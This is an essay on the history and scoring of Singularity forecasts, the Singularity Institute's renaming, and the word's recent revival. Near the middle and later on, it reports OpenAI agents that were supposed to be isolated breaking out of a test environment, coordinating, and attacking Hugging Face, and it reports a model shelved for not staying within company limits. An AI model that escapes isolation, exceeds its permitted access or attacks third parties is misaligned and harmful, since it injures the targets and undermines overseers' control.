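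His actual forecasts are in an appendix, where he estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if nobody intervened and none of the other listed technologies came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He first put even odds on its arrival by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investment. Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular machinery he had in mind. He also expected adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality by 2015 and headbands linking minds to computers by 2020. Of the dates that have passed, the one for AI looks the least wrong.

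Some of these forecasts are hard to score because they assume that no other technology comes first. Suppose a superhuman AI appears in 2030 and works out how to upload people a year later. Uploading would then have come nine years before Yudkowsky's date, but his estimate would be neither right nor wrong, because it assumed a world without such an AI.

In 1998, Yudkowsky thought that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could produce a superhuman AI in five years if it had hardware with the power of a brain. Nobody started such a project at the time. Technology companies now spend far more than the Manhattan Project cost, but they are building a different kind of AI from the one he designed, so his claim remains untested.

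### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil made many more predictions that can be checked. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in great detail. He later graded 108 of his own predictions for 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, together 94% of the total.

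Independent assessors were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%.

These percentages depend on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true, but complained that the second was only trivially true. A forecaster can raise his score by adding such safe statements, and one wrong assumption may lower it by making a series of connected predictions fail. Armstrong thought even 30% was well above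 chance because many of the predictions were specific, but he had no other forecaster from 1999 to compare Kurzweil with.

The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a later assessment by volunteers in which 24% of the ratings were true or weakly true and 67% were false or weakly false. Kurzweil lost many points on virtual reality. He had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that callers could not tell whether the other person was in the room, and an equally convincing artificial sense of touch.

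Kurzweil's best-known prediction for 2029 is still open. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote him as saying that a computer will pass the Turing test by then, meaning that it will convince human judges in conversation that it is a person, and they treat this as a model of a checkable forecast. But the result could depend on details the prediction leaves out, such as how long the judges talk to the machine and how hard they try to expose it.

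### The signs Vinge told people to watch

Vinge also described signs to expect along the way, so readers can check part of his reasoning before 2030. Hardware growth levelling off in the early 2000s would have been one sign that the Singularity was *not* coming. A commenter on Armstrong's assessment noted that the speed of single processors did flatten, falling behind the total power of supercomputers. But manufacturers made many processors work side by side, so total computing power continued to grow.

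Much of the recent growth in computing power comes from spending. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. A company can double its computing power by buying twice as many chips, even if the chips don't improve. This kind of growth could stop for financial reasons even if engineers met no technical obstacles. In 1999, Yudkowsky had a similar worry, that people would stop wanting faster machines and manufacturers would then lack the money for new factories. He hoped for "ultracomputing", software useful enough to justify enormous amounts of hardware, and AI has become that software.

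The second sign was true and persistent unemployment. Vinge specified that jobs moving from one sector to another would not count. This has not appeared so far. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This may be how lasting unemployment starts, but it could also be a change in whom companies hire first.

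Unemployment may be a poor sign in any case. Yudkowsky pointed out that when fewer people can produce everything a society needs, the others do not have to become idle. Living standards can rise, people can take on some great common project, or they can create a lot of paperwork, which he thought was mainly what had happened in the American economy.

Vinge gave a related sign that is easier to observe, that the most effective research groups would stop being short of scientists and engineers. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May. Anthropic is describing its own product, and a research group needs more than code. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, so something other than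 writing code was limiting releases.

The clearest sign is the change in how people build complex systems. In 1998 Vinge guessed that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. He was probably a few years early but right about the direction. Engineers now train large neural networks on examples instead of specifying in advance what they will do. METR described an extreme case in August 2026. During a test of hacking ability that July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

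Vinge went further and expected people to accept this unpredictability even where lives depended on it. He thought biological methods would be more reliable for very large systems, and remarked that people had trusted their lives to dogs before. AI companies do not yet seem to agree. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the company's limits in internal tests.

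Murphy's Counterpoint is Vinge's logarithmic limit on software, under which exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in ability. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen roughly linearly. The top score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and since 2024 it has risen by around 14 points a year. But METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years. The Counterpoint seems true on the first measure and false on the second, though both cover much the same series of systems. Chess ratings have the same problem. Vinge's broader worry, that large software projects would keep failing and machines would never get near human ability, looks much less plausible than it did in 1998.

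### What studies of AI forecasts found

A few famous forecasters may be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at a larger sample. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, had collected them from the literature. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

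Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Vinge's range becomes 2017, 24 years after he wrote. Vague statements required a judgement. Good's "within the twentieth century" could be a range starting in 1965, which gives a midpoint of 1982 and a forecast of 17 years, or a deadline of 2000, which gives a forecast of 35 years.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. This did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala, because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and most people who forecast AI never find out. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

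They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but this finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The authors had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. An AI researcher who explained his reasoning could end up among the non-experts, and Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, by the forecaster's field:

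| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ after all. People trying to build general AI expected it soonest. This may be because they knew more, but people who expect success are also more likely to choose that work. After the correction, every group except the last still favored dates about twenty years away, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

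The study also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. The law also implies that older forecasters should predict nearer dates, but the predictions did not show this pattern. Grace's correction does not affect this result, because it did not depend on who was an expert.

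### The dates people give in 2026

Forecasters in 2026 disagree about as much as those of the 1990s did, partly because they are forecasting different things. In July, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires one program to pass several tests of language, mathematics and game-playing, while the second requires a system to pass harder tests and be able to assemble a complicated model car.

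In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when they expected general AI, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defined general AI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if that happened. The median among people with an excellent forecasting record was 2047. These dates are 24 and 21 years away, within the range already common in Armstrong and Sotala's data. The institute says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

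*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures, uses METR's measurements to estimate that the time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Moravec's formula for hardware can turn this rate into a date. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would need about seven doublings, or some 30 months, to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which would happen in the autumn of 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would happen in the spring of 2030. But nobody knows whether a year is the right threshold. A machine that could do a month's work might be enough to speed up AI research greatly, and one that could do a year's programming might still be poor at other things. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

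Vinge's limit of 2030 falls between the two Metaculus dates and twenty years before the median expert's date. The Metaculus and expert forecasts are not about a mind far beyond human level, so comparing their dates with Vinge's requires adding the length of the takeoff.

### Right dates and wrong reasons

If the Singularity happens in 2029, Vinge will have been right, but this would be only modest evidence that he reasoned well. His window from 2005 to 2030 covers 26 years. Someone who knew only that the event would come in the next hundred years, and picked a 26-year window at random, would have about a 26% chance of being right. If a sound method would succeed 80% of the time, a correct prediction should roughly triple the odds that Vinge's method was sound, but someone who strongly doubted it beforehand should still doubt it.

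The popularity of twenty-year forecasts weakens the evidence further. If people in every decade say that AI is twenty years away, those who happen to say it twenty years before the event will be right without any special knowledge. To judge their reasoning, one would have to count the earlier forecasters who used it and were wrong.

A forecaster can also get a trend right and still be wrong about why it matters. Consumer graphics cards now perform about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, which was Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, so his hardware forecast did well. But Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only steady work, which is fairly predictable when many engineers contribute, from progress that needs new ideas, which is not. Nobody could have predicted from chip prices when a successful learning method would appear, and a forecast of AI based on hardware works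 only if the ideas arrive in time. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* made this point about speech recognition and machine translation. Kurzweil's 2019 predictions for these technologies came true just in time, but the commenter doubted that anyone could have foreseen this in 1999 by extending the methods of the day.

Yudkowsky predicted that AI would first be most useful for writing and repairing computer programs, and that this would help people build better AI. Both predictions look good in 2026. But he planned to build this AI by designing the parts of a mind by hand and writing them in a new programming language, and he denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Companies have since made most of their progress by training fairly simple networks on vast amounts of data, with more hardware than people in 1999 expected to use for one program.

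## Why the word lost standing, and how it came back

In the early 2010s some of the people most concerned with superintelligence stopped calling its arrival the Singularity. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. By the summer of 2026 the heads of several large AI companies were using the word in public again, though seldom in Vinge's sense.

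### What declined

Newspaper coverage suggests that the public had not lost interest. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examines over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, drawn from more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz paid three people per paragraph to mark the hopes and fears about AI that it expressed. The share of articles discussing AI was lowest in 1995, two years after Vinge's paper, and rose steeply from late 2009. The fear of losing control of AI became more than three times as common in these articles as it had been in the 1980s.

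The trend in that fear is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a paragraph counted as a mention if just one of its three readers saw the fear in it. But Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, so worry about powerful machines was spreading in the same years that the Singularity Institute changed its name.

The word itself is harder to trace. Fast and Horvitz also asked their readers to mark hopes and fears about a singularity, but they mention no trend in either. Their search would also have missed any paragraph about the Singularity that did not contain "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Exploding Topics, a company that tracks popular searches, put the growth in searches for "AI singularity" at 614% in September 2025. That would be a rise from about 1,400 searches to 9,900, which is still a small number, and it doesn't show what happened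 around 2013.

The word lost standing mainly with AI researchers and with people who wanted AI researchers to listen to them. The institute gave it up even though it had an audience. Its annual conference drew about 1,000 people, according to a notice that IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, sent out in December 2012. Scholars also kept using the word. The collection *AI and the Singularity* reprints journal papers from 2017 and 2018, several of them sceptical.

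### How the meaning drifted

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In his plan for bringing about the Singularity, he had already worried about what would happen to the idea once it spread. He wanted to win over programmers and Internet tycoons without politicians and television producers noticing, but admitted that this was probably impossible. He thought every kind of idea about the Singularity would eventually circulate, so its supporters would need to spread favourable ones early.

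He added to the variety of definitions himself. Under what he called the old definition, the Singularity was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. For "Singularitarians", whose cause was to bring it about, it was the existence of at least one such mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe.

Many other people used the word for the acceleration of technology in general, as Stiegler had in his 1989 story. In June 2004 the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling gave a talk in San Francisco called *The Singularity* (2004), whose organisers introduced the word as the most common shorthand for "the runaway acceleration of technology". A year later Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something like a merger of people and computers around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*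 (2026). The book brought this already common meaning to a much larger public.

The institute contributed to this drift. Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded its conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Organisers advertised the 2009 summit as devoted to understanding "increasing intelligence and accelerating change". By 2012 the programme, still listed on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, included Steven Pinker on the history of violence, Linda Avey on personal genomics and Temple Grandin on how different people think. Kurzweil had meanwhile co-founded Singularity University, which taught students and business leaders about fast-moving technologies. Some people around it said "Singularity" when they meant the university.

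In a 2007 essay on his website, Yudkowsky tried to restore some order by dividing discussions of the Singularity into three schools. He calls Kurzweil's view Accelerating Change. The Event Horizon is Vinge's view that nobody can predict the future once something smarter than humans is running it. The Intelligence Explosion is Good's idea of machines that design better machines.

These three ideas do not fit together well in an argument, though a speaker can easily mix them in one lecture. Someone who extends a curve to 2045 and describes the result assumes that past trends will remain a guide, but on the Event Horizon view they stop being one when smarter minds take over. An intelligence explosion could happen even if both views were wrong. A programmer might find the right design for a self-improving machine in a decade when chips had stopped improving, and people who knew the machine's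 goals might foresee much of what it did.

Hanson had run into this problem in 1998, when he complained in the discussion among Finney and colleagues that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. Arguments broke up into lists of possibilities, and no single view got enough criticism to improve. Kurzweil's success did not cause that confusion, but it made strangers likely to associate the word with one particular meaning, which was not the institute's.

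### Why the institute changed its name

By 2010 the institute's research had moved a long way from hardware curves. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that AI was probably a software problem that would require new insight, not a hardware problem that would "fall to Moore's Law". They did not claim to know when an intelligence explosion would come. They were mainly concerned with a machine's goals, because a superintelligent machine could wipe people out without malice if it had other uses for the energy and materials they need to live. They therefore wanted to find benevolent motivations that would last while the machine rewrote itself.

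Chip prices have little bearing on that problem. But the same paper mentions "a positive Singularity" and plans for more Summits. The institute had therefore changed its subject at least two years before it changed its name, and it saw no contradiction between the two at the time.

In 2012, someone at the institute argued for a new name in the forum post *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. A potential supporter had once sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", read no further, and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary did not mention. A friend in Britain never used the word when discussing AI risk, because people he knew thought the accelerating-change version was "a bit mental". The writer blamed this on the success of Kurzweil's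 book. Explaining the word's different meanings made things worse, because it could sound to an outsider like a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with technology curves.

In the comments, one reader reported that a prestigious academic had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another asked whether there was any rigorous evidence for such an expensive name change. The evidence was only anecdotal, but the institute was small and wanted to recruit mathematicians and computer scientists, and many such dismissals would have made that harder.

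The post said that the institute would almost certainly keep its name for another year, but it kept it for only a few months. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit and the institute's brand and web address. The institute agreed to find a new name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* he wrote that it had spent twelve years mostly building a movement and would now spend much more of its money on research. Most of the proceeds from the sale would go to a team working on "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI with reliably benevolent goals.

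In January 2013, the Singularity Institute announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). In some market research it had done, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". In a discussion among supporters, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one wrote that the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions.

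The change came that winter because of the sale, but people at the institute had wanted to drop the word before a buyer for it was publicly known. Yudkowsky was blunter on his website than the institute was in its official announcement. He wrote that the term had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", that his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's law, and that readers should forget the word.

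### The comparison with religion

Some of those connotations were religious, and three people sympathetic to the idea of a Singularity saw them too. In Hanson's 1998 exchange, the novelist David Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of bright people putting their faith in some form of transcendence, including Marxists, eugenicists, the nuclear power enthusiasts of the 1950s and the space colony enthusiasts of the 1970s. He noticed that such people often share a contempt for the society around them and hope for salvation outside it. Broderick regretted that Vinge's dates fell so close to the ones that superstitious people gave for the end of the world. Sandberg warned that the "transcension", in which people become something wholly different, easily comes to be seen as Destiny and leaves its believers feeling helpless.

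The resemblance does not show that the prediction is false, since a person may long to be rescued from death and still be right about what machines will do. But it is a reason to look hard at how believers argue, including Brin himself. He thought a singularity highly likely because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative to a rapid growth in wisdom was "simply too awful to accept". Those dangers are a reason to hope for a singularity, but they are not evidence that one will happen.

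The comparison with religion cannot by itself explain the decline, because it was well established before the change in 2012. It was familiar in 1998, two years before Yudkowsky and his co-founders chose the institute's name, and "techno-rapture" was already a nickname for the Singularity when Sterling lectured in 2004. More probably, the comparison made the confusion with Kurzweil more damaging to the institute. A researcher who thought the institute was just extrapolating trends in chip performance might merely have disagreed with it, but one who also suspected a cult had no reason to read the summary.

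### What the sceptics said

Missed dates are a weaker explanation for the word's decline. When the institute changed its name, Vinge's range would not end for another 17 years, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 16 years away. Only Yudkowsky's targets of 2005 and 2010 had passed. Neither the forum post nor the announcements of the sale and the new name mention a failed forecast. Vinge's own doubts did not come from missed dates either, since he had already ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome in 1998.

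Outsiders were less patient. In January 2013 the website Edge published Sterling's answer to its annual question, what people should worry about, and he told them not to worry about the Singularity. It was "just not happening", he wrote, because all the symptoms were absent. Computer hardware was not running out of control, and machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. People were getting what Vinge had said they would get *without* a Singularity, a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. Above all, he argued, the Singularity had no business model. No powerful group wanted one, and Google, which had just hired Kurzweil as an engineer, was a commercial firm that would not pay to end the human era.

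Sterling's description of 2013 was fair enough, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to want a Singularity before anyone would finance it. Technology companies have since spent money on improving AI because customers would pay for each improvement, and some of those improvements now help build the next ones.

Kevin Kelly's objection has held up better. In his essay "Thinkism", which the institute's newsletter summarised, he argued, much as More had, that research cannot be sped up much because it depends on processes that take a fixed time. To find out whether a treatment extends human life, for example, researchers have to wait while cells grow and bodies age. Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute replied that a greater intelligence could break such problems into parts, infer more from less data, and run experiments faster and in parallel.

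Who is right depends on the problem. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand drugs in the time one laboratory needs to test one, but they save no time when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Kelly's point is strong for medicine and rather weak for software, where many experiments take minutes. It is also an objection only to how quickly change would come. A superhuman mind that took fifty years to change the world could still be impossible for people to understand.

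### Chalmers restates the argument

While the institute was losing patience with the word, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to rescue the reasoning behind it. In a paper first published in 2010 he set the argument out in a form that other philosophers could attack premise by premise. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that surpasses the cleverest human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. Leaving out some qualifications, the argument runs:

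1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Chalmers made each premise conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a disaster or a decision by people or machines not to go on. He also allowed "before long" to mean centuries and "soon after" to mean decades.

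The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers supported it by supposing that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence, but if the gains shrink quickly enough, as Hanson expected, it may never get far. Chalmers had identified the central disagreement in the 1998 debate, though he could not settle it either.

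Chalmers kept the word "singularity" but dropped two of the things that had made it controversial. His argument does not depend on dates predicted from hardware trends, and it does not include Vinge's claim that people cannot understand what comes after the singularity. In fact, the second half of his paper discusses what values people should try to give such machines. The institute kept much the same argument but stopped using the word.

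### The return of the vocabulary

The word began to come back with the chatbots. In June 2023 Axios, in *The singularity is here, again*, still called it a staple of "both visionary belief and fringe rhetoric", and suggested that a singularity might have to wait years for quantum computers or fusion power. On 10 June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the word in the title of an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," Altman wrote, adding that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

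The metaphor had changed its meaning. Nothing that crosses the event horizon of a black hole can return, not even light, so nobody outside can see in. Vinge cared about the inability to see in. In his 1983 piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he called the transition "impenetrable" and wrote that the world would pass far beyond human understanding. Altman used the image for a process that had begun and would not turn back, and he described what it was like inside. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to be the point where AI begins to improve itself, which is Good's idea, not Vinge's.

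People argued fiercely on social media about Altman's claim that humanity had passed the event horizon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his views but objected that he was trying to persuade readers everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman went further in July 2026, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Elon Musk said the same on X.

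Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attack did not prove this. The agents had crossed a boundary, but they were still trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. He thought a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. This is a stricter test than Vinge's, since a superhuman mind might well pursue a goal that someone else gave it. But Jackson did name something people could look for. If the transformation is gradual and life goes on as normal, as Altman expects, people can take each new ability of AI as a sign that it has begun, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against that claim.

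Claims that a singularity has already happened are about as old as the term. Vinge first spoke of a technological singularity in 1982. At an AI conference that same year, he recalled in 1998, an audience member suggested that a gentle version had already happened centuries earlier.

By August 2026 the word was common enough that a news headline could leave it out. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Thirteen years earlier, Sterling had named Google as the company that would never finance a singularity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred "the AI exponential", which suggests a different picture, because one can extend an exponential curve to predict next year's value.

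Axios defined the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and reported that the industry had not fully reached it. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the data centres. Axios also described an intelligence explosion that might transform civilisation faster than humanity could "understand or control". This is closer to Vinge's view than anything Altman said, but it attributes the difficulty to speed, so people could catch up if events slowed down. Vinge thought strongly superhuman minds would remain beyond our understanding however long we studied them.

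The researchers who write about an intelligence explosion are also trying to forecast it. In September 2026, Exame reported on a paper by more than twenty of them in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. They tentatively extrapolated that by the middle of 2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. This forecast is about the approach to superhuman machines, where Vinge also thought trends were some guide. It neither uses nor contradicts his claim about what comes afterwards. The same is true of Altman's 2025 statement that humanity was close to building superintelligence, which on Vinge's definition describes the years before the Singularity.

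Governments took up a related term, "super intelligence". After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it an AI dialogue in its own statement. A few days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Under the accord, the Associated Press reported, the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The signatories were thinking of the companies' present and coming systems, most of which are not superintelligent in the older sense. They also assumed that an auditor could judge whether such a system was safe, which would be impossible if Vinge was right about strongly superhuman minds.

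## Whether anything beyond the Singularity could be known: the debate of 1998

Vinge's belief that people could never understand strongly superhuman minds rested mainly on a comparison with animals. He used several animals in 1993 and settled on a goldfish a few years later. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (More, 2024) reprints parts of a 1997 interview in which Vinge imagines bringing Mark Twain to the present in a time machine. He thought one could explain how the modern world works to Twain within a day or two, and that Twain would love it, but that a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless".

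### The goldfish and the wall

Twain could not have predicted 1997, but he could understand it once somebody told him about it. The goldfish cannot follow any explanation at all. Vinge thought that people would be in the goldfish's position after the Singularity, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Strongly superhuman minds will be as far above humans as humans are above goldfish.
2. Goldfish cannot understand humans, however patiently anyone explains.
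3. So humans will not be able to understand strongly superhuman minds.
4. Those minds will decide what happens after the Singularity.
5. So humans cannot know what will happen after it.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, that nobody can predict what they do not understand.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge described how this affected science fiction writers who tried to carefully work out the consequences of technology. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they ran into it within decades. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) quotes Vinge as saying he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

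Vinge's other reason was that the strongly superhuman minds he expected would copy themselves, merge and change size, while human ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that stay much the same and communicate through slow channels such as speech. Suppose a mind makes a copy of itself to do a week of dull work, then merges with the copy and keeps its memories. The merger leaves one mind fewer, but it is hard to say that anyone has died, or that anyone exploited anyone else. Vinge concluded that the new era would not fit the old notions of good and evil. He still thought some ethics would apply, perhaps with rules for distinguishing one self from another by how fast they exchange thoughts.

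This is a better argument than the goldfish analogy because Vinge specified which human concepts would fail and why. But to make it, he had to predict in some detail what the new minds would be like, so he was already assuming that something beyond the Singularity could be known.

### Hanson on abstract thought

In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) asked for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's idea. The commentators objected most often to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In Vinge's experience, critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

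Hanson, in his own comment, denied that all creatures fall on a single scale of intelligence, with each unable to understand those far above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can, thanks to language, and he regarded this ability as a threshold. A pocket calculator does a few fixed kinds of sum, while a programmable computer can run any program that fits in its memory. Similarly, a creature with abstract language can learn about minds in general, including minds more capable than its own. Hanson allowed that the most capable new minds might require concepts nobody has yet, but saw no reason why people could not learn or develop them. Groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

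Damien Sullivan made the argument more exact. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Sullivan therefore compared the gap between humans and superhumans to the gap between a computer with four kilobytes of memory and one with sixteen megabytes. He thought that believing in a larger kind of gap, like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, was a matter of faith. He admitted that if he was wrong, he might never find out.

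Hanson and Sullivan seriously weakened the goldfish analogy. The gap between goldfish and humans includes the beginning of abstract thought, which can happen only once, and nobody has shown that a similar threshold lies above us. But a person can carry out a procedure without understanding it. A clerk who worked through a chess program by hand would produce all its moves without learning why they were good. A person would also need about 114 years, without sleep, to retrace one hour of thought by a mind that thinks a million times faster.

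Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only points that gave him a contrary intuition. He apologised that several of these relied on assumptions about superhuman minds, particularly a comparison to computer systems spread over many machines. His doubt can be stated more precisely using a later essay, *Are there cognitive realms?*, which considers whether there are radically different ways of thinking, each with no limit on how much it can understand. If there are, people might find it very hard to interpret a mind that had developed a different way of thinking, even if Hanson is right that human understanding has no ceiling. The essay leaves open whether such ways of thinking exist.

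### Finney's insects

In the open discussion with colleagues, Hal Finney accepted the comparison with lower animals and applied it to insects. Insects probably understand nothing in our sense of the word, so it means little to say that they do not understand humans. But their instincts amount to a rough model of the world, and Finney proposed asking whether that model predicts human behaviour at the level of detail the insect uses. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, the model works. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have benefited greatly from living near humans. By analogy, we might draw simple and correct conclusions about superhuman minds even if their thoughts were far beyond us.

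Finney's insects challenge the assumption that prediction requires understanding, because they predict without understanding. Twain, on Vinge's own account, could understand the world of 1997 even though he could not have predicted it. So even a perfect goldfish analogy would not show that people can know nothing about what superhuman minds will do.

Finney's examples are rather optimistic. Butterflies evolved to flee from large animals because those that fled left more offspring, but people will have had no such history with superhuman minds. Finney also chose mostly insects that flourished. Insects in a marsh may have instincts just as good as a cockroach's, but avoiding large moving things doesn't protect them when people drain the marsh. Simple models work as long as the more powerful party keeps behaving in similar ways, and Vinge expected great novelty.

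Vinge does not answer Finney in either of his two posts in the published selection. In one, he estimated that the change would be like the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". The choice of animal matters a lot to Finney's argument, because a chimpanzee can learn its keeper's habits and knows when to expect food.

### Nielsen on odds and limits

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". In his view, we can predict an event to some degree whenever we have reason to think one outcome more likely than another. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. If the world after the Singularity were completely unpredictable, no future would be more likely than any other.

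That position is hard even to state consistently, because a person who claims to know nothing still has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. If the possible futures are that humans survive and that they die out, and both are equally likely, survival has a chance of one half. If survival on Earth and survival only elsewhere are counted as separate futures, there are three, and with equal odds survival has a chance of two thirds.

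But unequal odds are not necessarily good ones. The odds on Clinton were based on polls and earlier elections, and there has been no earlier Singularity to base odds on.

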